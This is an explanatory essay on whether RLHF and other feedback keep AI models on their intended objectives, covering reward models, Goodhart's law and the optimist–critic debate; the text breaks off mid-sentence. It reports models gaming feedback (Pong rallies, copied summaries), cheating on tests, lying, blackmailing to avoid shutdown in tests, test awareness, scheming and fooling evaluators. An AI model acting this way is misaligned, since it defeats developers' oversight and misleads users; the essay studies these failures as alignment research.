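# Does feedback keep AI models on their intended objectives?

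## What feedback is and the two jobs it does

Feedback, in AI development, is any judgement of a model's output that developers use to train or assess the model. The judge may be a person, a computer program or another AI model, and the judgement may be as simple as a thumbs-up. Feedback shapes much of the behaviour of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers mostly use feedback to move a model from the first objective to the second.

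Feedback trains the model so that its later outputs earn better judgements, and it shows developers how well the model behaves. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, describes human feedback as a signal for both evaluating and improving language models, and compares it to the feedback mechanisms in physical machines. Those machines are simpler, and engineers know how they fail. Developers want both jobs to serve the intended objective, which is what they want the model to do rather than whatever earns a high score. One argument is that using the same signal for both jobs is a safeguard, because the judgement that reveals an error also corrects it. Whether it does depends on how good the judgements are and what happens to them during training.

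### A thermostat with a faulty sensor

Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, use the word feedback for any arrangement in which two or more systems influence each other. For example, a heater warms a room, and a sensor turns the heater up or down in response to the room's temperature. The thermostat, the first example in the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* course, holds a room at a chosen temperature, the set point, while doors open, the weather changes and people come and go. Nobody has to foresee these disturbances, because the sensor registers any drop in temperature, whatever its cause, and the heater warms the room back to the set point.

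Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads 2 degrees low and someone sets the thermostat to 20. The heater runs until the sensor reads 20, and the thermostat then holds the room at 22. The display shows 20, which matches the setting, and it would still match if the sensor were off by 5 degrees. The same sensor controls the heater and supplies the displayed temperature, so its error changes the room's temperature without showing up on the display.

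Making a heater's control stronger does not correct the error caused by a faulty sensor. *Feedback control systems*, a set of lecture notes by Boyd, works through the example of an electric heater that should keep a plate at 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The controller adds or removes power in proportion to the error it measures, and the gain is the strength of that response. With a gain of 10, stray heat that would have warmed the plate by 5 degrees warms it by only about 0.45 degrees. By the same equations, if the sensor reads 2 degrees low, the plate settles 1.8 degrees too hot, while the reading is within 0.2 degrees of the target. At a gain of 100, the stray heat warms the plate by only 0.05 degrees, but the faulty sensor makes it 1.98 degrees too hot, and the reading is nearly perfect. Boyd notes that with no feedback, a faulty sensor would not affect the plate's temperature.

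Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, gives the general formula. Write $r$ for the set point, $n$ for the sensor's error, $d$ for an outside disturbance and $L$ for the gain around the whole loop. The output $y$ is then

$$y = \frac{L}{1+L}\,(r - n) + \frac{1}{1+L}\,d$$

The set point and the sensor's error affect the loop only through their difference, $r - n$, so the loop responds to a sensor that reads 2 degrees low exactly as it would to a set point 2 degrees higher. The two fractions always add up to one, so reducing the effect of disturbances lets more of the sensor's error through. Strong feedback therefore makes a system track its sensor, including the sensor's errors. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists this among the bad properties of feedback, along with instability. Engineers can filter out noise that changes faster than the quantity they are measuring, but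 a constant error has the same effect as a different set point. To find it, someone has to check the temperature with a second thermometer outside the loop.

When developers train an AI model, the grader, meaning whatever assigns the score, is the sensor. Unlike a thermometer, whose error stays the same however hard the heater works, a grader may be accurate on some outputs and badly wrong on others. Training can then push the model towards the outputs that the grader overrates.

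### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known way of training on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it at OpenAI to improve summaries of Reddit posts. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to all kinds of instructions that customers had typed into OpenAI's software. They started from GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes), and called the result InstructGPT.

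OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who first wrote examples of good answers. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, supervised fine-tuning, gives the later steps a reasonable starting model.

Next, the labelers ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the preferred answer may still be wrong, because labelers only judge it against the other answers shown, and all of them may be wrong.

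People cannot judge every output of a model in training, so the team then trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, the score $r(x,y)$. A formula from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry turns two scores into a prediction:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

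If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, which is the reward model's predicted chance that a labeler would pick A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A single score therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues chose it so that the labelers' own written answers averaged zero.

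Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until these predictions fit the labelers' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. In the second case, the adjustment moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The finished reward model predicted its own labelers' choices 72% of the time, close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other, about 73%.

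The last step is reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a score. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human judgements attached. The model, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi$, does not maximise the score alone. It maximises

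$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and the model's own answers. The fraction compares how likely the model is to give the answer now with how likely the starting model was to give it. Say the model has become 20 times as likely to give a certain answer. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the model pays a penalty of 0.3, and an answer that scores 2 counts for 1.7. Averaged over many answers, the logarithm is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence.

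The penalty has more than one purpose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, used it to keep the model from settling on a few stock answers and to keep its outputs within the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model learns from comparisons between outputs of a certain kind, and its scores for very different outputs are guesswork. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The standard recipe therefore treats the reward model as unreliable, and $\beta$ sets how far developers let its scores steer training.

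A reward model is a proxy, a measurable but indirect stand-in for the intended objective. The labelers had only the prompt to go on, so they guessed what the customer wanted. The reward model then approximated the labelers' judgments, and it alone scored the outputs while the policy was being trained. Developers can update this process by collecting comparisons on the improved model's outputs, training a new reward model and repeating the reinforcement learning. Other methods remove a step. Direct Preference Optimization, for example, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

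### Who or what does the judging in 2026

Hired raters remain the reference point for other kinds of feedback. Lambert reports that a small contract for their judgements costs around half a million dollars and delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. Lambert adds that developers may discard much of the early material because its quality is poor. The instructions to raters are long documents that cover many corner cases.

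Users give judgements for free. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers and asked which they preferred, many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the website Arena lets visitors vote between two models' answers. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one the user picks. Lambert notes that some companies train on such votes while others use them only to compare models. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, also counts what users reveal in their conversation logs as feedback, even when they don't vote.

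AI judges work from written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to criticise and compare outputs. A newer variant uses rubrics, which split quality into explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a single reward. This extends training to tasks without a right answer, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that it depends strongly on the quality of the judge. DeepSeek-V4, a recent Chinese model, uses a language model to generate assessments for tasks that are hard to verify, according to the technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026).

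Automatic checks don't rely on opinion. A program runs the model's code against a set of tests, or compares its answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Developers call the resulting training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The signal has little noise, but it exists only where a program can check correctness. Somebody still has to decide what earns a reward and how much, because a correct proof may be needlessly long and code that passes every test may be impossible to maintain.

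Most developers combine several of these sources, but the proportions are hard to determine from outside. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

### One signal, three uses

Developers can use a feedback signal to update a model, to choose between versions of it, and to report how good the chosen version is. The last two are both forms of assessment and are easy to confuse. Ouyang and colleagues used their labelers' preferences for all three purposes.

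The updating is the reinforcement learning described above. For the choosing, the team picked the final supervised model by its reward-model score on validation prompts. The supervised models began to get worse at predicting unseen demonstrations, the usual measure, after one pass through the data. The team trained them for sixteen passes because longer training raised both the reward model's scores and the human ratings. To make the comparison with InstructGPT fair, two team members also held a contest to write the best introductory text for plain GPT-3, and the entry with the highest reward-model score won.

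For the reporting, the main measure was how often labelers from the same team of about 40 preferred one model's answers to another's. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to the largest GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

These effects are large, and Ouyang and colleagues tested whether they held beyond the training data. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to that data. A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so it is unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of 40 people. This check would not reveal an error common to both groups. If people in general overrate a confident tone, the new labelers will overrate it too. The evidence is firmer on the narrower question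 of how often the models made things up. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT did so 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

Choosing between versions of a model is a form of optimisation, even though, unlike training, it changes no parameters. If sixteen versions are equally good and a test scores each with a random error (standard deviation 1 point), the highest score will be, on average, almost 1.8 points too high. A developer who picks that version has selected for luck, and publishing its score would overstate the model's quality by the same 1.8 points on average. Scoring the chosen version on a fresh test, with new random errors, would correct the published figure.

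A winner that owed its score to a lasting taste of the judges would keep its advantage if the same judges voted again. A taste for length is a plausible case. Stiennon and colleagues found that differences in length explained about a third of the advantage that their largest feedback-trained model had over its supervised counterpart. Whether the judges were right to prefer longer summaries is partly a matter of taste, but a second vote could not settle it.

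Developers can also apply selection to single answers, by having the model write many answers to one prompt, scoring them with a reward model and showing the user only the highest-scoring one. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment in which this method led to about as much overoptimisation (the proxy score rises as true quality falls) as reinforcement learning did. For this reason, a held-out evaluation, in the strict sense, is a test that has played no part in training the model or in choosing between versions of it. A test that developers consult every week to decide which version to keep is no longer held out, even if the model never trained on its questions.

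### The training loop and the development loop

Updating happens inside the training loop, the automatic cycle in which a grader scores outputs and an algorithm changes the model's parameters. This cycle repeats many thousands of times without anyone reading the outputs. Choosing and reporting happen in the slower development loop around it, in which developers assess a model, notice problems and change how they train it. They may rewrite the instructions to raters, replace the grader or add a new kind of data. The development loop is also a feedback loop, with the evaluations as its sensor and the developers as its controller. If the evaluations rest on the same judgements as the training, the development loop will miss the problems that the training loop misses.

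In the 2019 OpenAI project that produced *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labelers rated the model's summaries highly, as the training intended, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor. The labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, so the model had learned to copy. More training on the same judgements would not have fixed this, and anyone judging the project by the labelers' ratings would have considered it a success.

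Stiennon and colleagues fixed the problem through the development loop. They collected judgements in large batches and retrained between batches, instead of collecting them continuously during training. They also gave the labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often labelers and researchers agreed. The labelers eventually agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The researchers' own reading of the summaries served as a check from outside the loop. They could make this check because a person can read a Reddit post and a 48-token summary of it and form an opinion in a minute or so.

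InstructGPT is a second case, and here the test involved no preferences. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, although the labelers liked its answers much better. Ouyang and colleagues then mixed some of the original next-word training back into the reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the lost performance and hardly changed the labelers' ratings.

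## The case that feedback keeps models on their intended objectives

InstructGPT's developers noticed that training had made the model worse at reading comprehension, changed the training, and recovered most of the loss. Optimists about feedback expect this to keep happening as models improve. People judge what a model does, training moves the model towards what they approve of, and developers deal with the errors that remain. Jan Leike has defended versions of this view since 2018, at DeepMind, at OpenAI and now at Anthropic. He works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, defends a more guarded version. Their case rests on four premises:

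1. Judges recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it.
2. Their judgements still show what is wrong with a model after developers have trained the model on them.
3. Training on the judgements instils the intended objective.
4. Developers find and fix the remaining errors before these do great harm.

None of these has to hold perfectly. If training removes 90% of a model's faults and the developers' tests then catch 90% of the rest, only 1% of the original faults survive, and another round would reduce that further. But this assumes that the tests catch the faults training missed as readily as any others. If the tests rely on the same judgements as the training, they may catch none of those faults, leaving 10% of the original faults however many rounds the developers run. So the optimists' case requires fairly good judgements and some variety in how developers check models.

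### Judging is easier than doing

Someone who wants a fair summary or a clean table can rarely write a rule that identifies a good one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing the rule with a reward model trained on the user's feedback. The proposal assumes that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough. People learn each other's intentions all the time, and image classifiers have learned to tell cats from dogs, although nobody can define the difference in pixels. The proposal also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train a model to do things they cannot do themselves.

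Leike and colleagues also argue that a suitable reward function must exist. If any course of behaviour avoids all the known problems, then that behaviour maximises some reward function, and a perfect optimiser of that function would behave well. Whether a reward model will learn this function from feedback is a separate, empirical question, and they warn that success is not guaranteed.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which Leike wrote at OpenAI, gives examples of work that is easier to judge than to do. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Scientific papers are a harder test because their quality is a matter of opinion. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while its reviewers together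 spend about 12 hours on it. Even so, committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, because each would reject most of them. The reviewers agreed more often than that with about an eightieth of the authors' effort, but they are far from reliable, and two committees that agree may both be wrong.

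Leike also lists exceptions, where work is harder to check than to do. Writing your own signature is easier than verifying one. Buyers of food supplements would need a laboratory to find out whether the pills contain what the label promises, and the market is full of poor products. The exception that matters most for AI is work designed to pass inspection. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in that model's training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would approve the code. Leike accepts that such work may be much harder to judge than honest work, but he hopes AI assistants will help people judge it.

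### From seeing an error to correcting it

To correct an error, developers have to know where it came from. A separate reward model helps because developers can examine it apart from the model it trains, which Leike and colleagues list as an advantage. If a chatbot gives a bad answer and the reward model scored it highly, the reward model is inaccurate and needs training on more comparisons. If the reward model gave the answer a low score, the score was right and the chatbot needs more training.

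Even if developers judge its behaviour well during training, a model could do well while learning a goal other than the intended one, then act on that goal when circumstances change. Leike argued in 2022 that simple methods might deal with this. If developers have a reward function they can trust in the new circumstances, it will give the model's behaviour low scores as soon as it goes wrong, and they can retrain the model on those scores. The problem of instilling the right goal then becomes one of judging behaviour well.

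This answer holds only if developers notice that circumstances have changed and update the reward model faster than the model's own behaviour changes them further. Where a single mistake could be disastrous, they also have to prevent the model from making it until they have corrected the reward model. Leike therefore wants evaluation to continue after release, so that a highly capable system always has some chance of being under supervision. He describes developers as "flying blind" if they stop evaluating and trust that good behaviour will carry over.

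Leike doesn't expect any one set of judgements to stay informative forever. He wrote in the same essay that models would at some point learn to fool their human evaluators, and that some metrics are useful "for a while before we need a better metric". He therefore relies on the weaker and more plausible premise that each measure works until developers replace it. Relying on this is safe if measures become less informative gradually and visibly. But if a score keeps rising while true quality falls, developers have no obvious reason to look for a better measure.

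### Does anything correct a model's motives?

In 2022 alignment researchers were debating a claim by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that once AI systems become very capable, their abilities will carry over to new situations better than their good intentions. One argument for this claim is that feedback exposes false beliefs more dependably than wrong motives. A model with false beliefs about the world makes bad predictions and its plans fail, so almost any difficult task will expose the fault, no matter who grades it. But a model that aims for approval will give the same answers as one that aims to help wherever helping earns approval, and both will score well.

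The optimists replied that training corrects motives too. Developers train models on data about people's preferences as well as data about the world, and the same kind of algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in response to both. Companies care about deceptive or harmful behaviour even when it doesn't threaten humanity, so they work hard on datasets that show safe behaviour. AI systems can help produce more of this data, and its quantity and variety can grow along with the models' abilities. Eventually the data might constrain even systems more capable than people.

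Instilling a goal may also take little computation. A model that has learned a great deal about the world already has the concept of helping someone, and training only has to make that concept the model's goal. Consistent with this, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's two stages of fine-tuning used less than 2% as much computation as training GPT-3.

The two sides differ mainly over what preference data penalise. The data penalise whatever the grader dislikes, so they count against a bad motive only when the grader can detect its effects. An answer that deceives every rater gets full marks, whereas a badly designed bridge falls down even if every inspector approved it. The optimists' reply therefore shows that training can shape motives as strongly as abilities, but not that it does so as accurately. Critics add that developers' methods for noticing problems are also imperfect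 measures.

Another of the optimists' arguments relies less on accurate feedback. AI companies compete on every task that makes money, so abilities should improve smoothly rather than in sudden jumps. Developers could then test their methods on slightly weaker systems before depending on them for stronger ones.

### A backflip and an endless game of Pong

By the time of this debate, the optimists could point to five years of experiments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari video games and picked the better clip in each pair. These choices trained a reward model, which in turn trained the agent, the program that moved the robot or played the game. As the agent improved,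 people compared clips of its latest behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips, landing upright each time, using about 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour to make. They could not see how to write a reward function for a backflip by hand, so the result is good evidence that people can teach a behavior they cannot specify. However, the researchers made the comparisons themselves and knew exactly what they were looking for.

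Most of the other tasks had an official score that the agent never saw, so the researchers could use it as an independent measure of performance. Most of the judges on these tasks were contractors who had read a description of one or two sentences. On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the official score.

The Atari results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the official score. An untrained agent hardly ever overtakes another car by chance, so it seldom earns points, but the judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agents that learned from human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because the judges saw only short clips, which are confusing in that game.

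The team also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. Some Pong agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A program supplied the comparisons in this experiment and always preferred the clip with the higher official score, so human error did not cause the failure. The comparisons covered only a beginner's play, and the reward model was unreliable in the new situations that the trained agent reached. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback needs to be "intertwined" with the training rather than supplied once.

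This supports the optimists. Fresh judgements can keep a reward model accurate as the agent changes, but only if the judges can still tell good behaviour from bad. That was easy in Pong, because the game displays the score and anyone can see when a rally drags on without either side scoring.

### InstructGPT as evidence

The 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 overstates InstructGPT's advantage, because plain GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to make it follow instructions, raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred it almost 80% of the time to versions of GPT-3 that the team had trained on large public collections of language tasks. Those collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification. About 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing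 or brainstorming, which people can judge but a simple program can't.

Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did. To test how far the reward models depended on particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. Guessing would give 50%, so most of what the models had learned was preferences the raters shared.

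Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that feedback from only about 50,000 comparisons had improved the ratings more than making the model 100 times larger would have. He added that he would have been amazed by a gain equal to even a fivefold increase in size.

The model could also follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code, even though more than 96% of its training data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a hint that it had generalised the idea of following instructions. However, they did not measure the effect, and the model often replied in English to requests in other languages. Following instructions was also only part of what its developers wanted. When explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced text that was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

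Some of InstructGPT's faults were easy to trace. When someone asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers had told raters to reward humility, and suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging. The raters' preferences probably caused this fault, which the researchers found by reading the answers. They believed that more data aimed at it would greatly reduce it.

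### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, developers were using far more reinforcement learning than they had for InstructGPT, and several of the resulting models behaved badly. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to cheating on programming tests and that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Most such models were willing to blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo, but now thinks it "didn't age well".

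His main evidence is automated auditing. A language model acting as the auditor receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people. It then tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and another language model judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models from May of that year, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

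Leike was most impressed by how simple the fixes were. Anthropic's researchers addressed the blackmail problem, which they call agentic misalignment, with examples for the model to imitate, new prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when Leike wrote.

These results support the claim that developers can find and repair errors, but they are weaker evidence that the models have the intended objective. Anthropic uses automated auditing to decide which remedies to apply, so the auditing is not a held-out evaluation. Leike calls it very imperfect but the best measure available, and notes that fixed tests and users' impressions show the same trend.

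A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is in a test. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.5 and removed a dataset that had made the model more aware of being tested. The finished model was much less aware of tests and also much less misaligned. If test awareness had only been hiding bad behaviour, more bad behaviour should have appeared after the change. This is reassuring about one model, but other changes in training may have contributed, and Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

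Barak (2026), in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, also sees more capable models becoming better aligned "across multiple measures", including compliance with their developers' written specification. The graphs are fake because they illustrate Barak's impressions and plot no data. In Barak's view, the most important good news is that alignment kept improving after models passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep them safe. It could have levelled off there as RLHF reached its limits. Barak connects the progress to a lack of significant scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and of collusion between models. As long as models don't collude, developers can use them to monitor each other, so oversight doesn't depend on people alone.

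Other researchers have become more optimistic for similar reasons. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". New models are very expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far been only somewhat better than their predecessors, so he thinks no single model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. These changes of mind show that the evidence has persuaded informed people, but they add little independent evidence because they are reactions to much the same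 models.

### What the optimists concede

In early 2026, Leike described current work as alignment "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman and researchers could still read and understand their outputs. People rely on that understanding when they write training data, check transcripts and decide whether a test measures anything useful. Once they lose it, he expects the work to resemble raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers, made little progress, and isn't sure why.

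Leike proposes getting round this by building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. It could then work out how to align more capable models while human experts could still follow its work. Barak rejects the idea that AI can take over from here, because reward hacking, dishonesty and vulnerability to attack remain unsolved, and alignment is improving too slowly for the growing stakes. Better alignment will take many rounds of experiments, and meanwhile companies will use AI for increasingly consequential work, including developing new AI. Barak adds that if models did begin to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already know a lot about their own situation.

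Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones. A comment on the essay proposed using today's well-aligned models to monitor the next generation. This could work for many generations if each is only slightly more capable than its monitors and the monitors' faults don't accumulate.

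Christiano, whose 2017 experiments began much of this work, now doubts there will be time for many more rounds. In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while their abilities are rapidly increasing.

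## The case that every feedback signal is a proxy that fails under pressure

The optimists expect developers to replace each measure when it stops working, which requires someone to notice that it has stopped. In the 2022 debate over Soares and Yudkowsky's claim, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this step has the same weakness as the training it is meant to correct, because whatever developers look at to find problems is another imperfect measure.

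### Noticing problems is feedback too

Wentworth begins with a simple feedback signal, such as human approval. Approval is a proxy for what people want, so training a model on it hard enough will produce outputs that people approve of but shouldn't. Many developers accept this and plan to notice how the signal fails, build a better one and repeat.

To notice a failure, they might read transcripts, run tests or wait for customers to complain. These checks steer the development loop, so over many rounds developers select models that look good on them. Wentworth regards whatever people look at in the end as the real feedback signal, and the reward inside the training loop as a means of improving it. (Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that rewards shape a model without becoming its goal. Wentworth answered that his argument was about the outer signal.)

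The outer signal is also a proxy, because people often can't tell where a problem occurred, even in hindsight. Developers could add a third check to catch what the second one misses, but that check would then be the outermost signal, and the same argument would apply to it. Wentworth concludes that feedback may be part of a method for aligning very powerful AI systems, but that the method must ultimately rest on something else.

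In the thermostat example, the second thermometer also has an error, but it is still useful because two instruments with unrelated errors seldom mislead in the same way. But the faults that survive both training and testing are the ones that neither could detect, so repeating the same checks won't reveal them. Wentworth shows that such faults can survive any fixed set of checks, but not how many there are or how serious they are.

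*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay Wentworth published the same year, gives a reason to expect serious failures. In its example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some bugs, but they also stop the software from reporting errors when it fails. Fewer errors appear on the dashboard, but customers are no better off, and the executive can no longer see the remaining bugs. Nobody has to plan this, since programmers are paid for any change that hides an error. Wentworth thinks RLHF similarly fixes some problems and makes the others harder to see, even when the model is too weak to deceive anyone on purpose.

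A commenter objected that Wentworth's essay divides the future into worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails, and so rules out in advance that RLHF could make the difference. Trial and error might work to some degree, RLHF might improve it, and safety might require only a certain level of success. Wentworth replied that companies will train away visible problems whether or not safety researchers help them, and that he thinks trial and error will almost certainly fail for very powerful AI. The commenter pointed out that Wentworth's main support was a long quotation from someone who considers the danger far smaller. The example of the executive makes hidden faults plausible, but it doesn't justify near-certainty, because an executive who also phoned some customers would learn about the silent failures.

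### Can AI help the judge?

One reply to Wentworth is that the judges can improve along with the models. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. In recursive reward modelling, developers use feedback to train AI assistants, which then help people judge the work of more capable systems. Advances in AI make models better at fooling judges and assistants better at exposing tricks, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

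Wentworth answers that if people give poor feedback, developers have nothing better to train the assistants on, so they would use what people rate as helpful, which is another proxy. Exposing a deception would also have to be easier than carrying it out in almost every case, because strong optimisation leads straight to the exceptions. He thinks real contests between deceivers and investigators show that there are many exceptions.

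*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of a medieval lord at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees the enemy run water through a heap of dung and mix the residue with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode. Another says the mixing is a ceremony that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord would need to know a lot of chemistry to judge their arguments, so their debate doesn't help him much. He could test the powder, but only by following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he can't trust.

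Defenders of feedback reply that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, where mistakes are not catastrophic. People will reliably say they don't want to be killed if they understand that a plan would kill them, and debate is supposed to give them that understanding. Wentworth notes that what people say they want often differs from what they choose, how satisfied they say they are and what they later wish they had chosen. This is a good objection to treating approval as a precise measure of human values, but a weaker one to using approval to rule out disasters, for which the lord's ignorance is the more serious problem.

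*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues, contrary to Wentworth, that judging outcomes is probably easy, so a model's grasp of what people value will extend further than its abilities. Experiments on debate can settle part of this disagreement by measuring, for example, how often a judge who knows less than the debaters picks the right answer.

Another proposal is to train on a prediction of the feedback people would have given if the AI system had not influenced them. Wentworth calls this a step in the right direction because it removes the incentive to change people's preferences. But the hypothetical feedback is still a proxy for what people want.

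### Goodhart's law in numbers

Wentworth assumes that a proxy will fail once optimisation is strong enough. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Its best-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How far the measure fails depends on what kind of error it contains.

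Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to a prompt and a grader picks the one with the highest score. The answers' true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true quality plus an unrelated error that follows the same bell curve. Quality and error each have a variance of 1, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 4.6.

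To find the winner's true quality, write $V$ for quality, $X$ for the error and $s$ for the score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\; s$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's true quality is about 2.3 and the other 2.3 points of its score are luck. If the error had four times the variance of quality, the winner would score about 7.2 but have a true quality of about 1.4.

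The score of 4.6 greatly overstates the answer's quality, but selection has still worked well. An average answer has a quality of 0, and a perfect grader would have picked one with a quality of 3.2. Choosing from a million answers instead of 1,000 would raise the winning score to 6.9 and its true quality to 3.4. The gap between score and quality grows, but quality keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula and note that with this kind of error alone, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Optimisation can therefore do harm only if the errors are of a different kind.

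### When rare errors are very large

Extreme values become rare very quickly on a bell curve, which therefore has light tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution they become rare slowly. Formally, an error $X$ is heavy-tailed if

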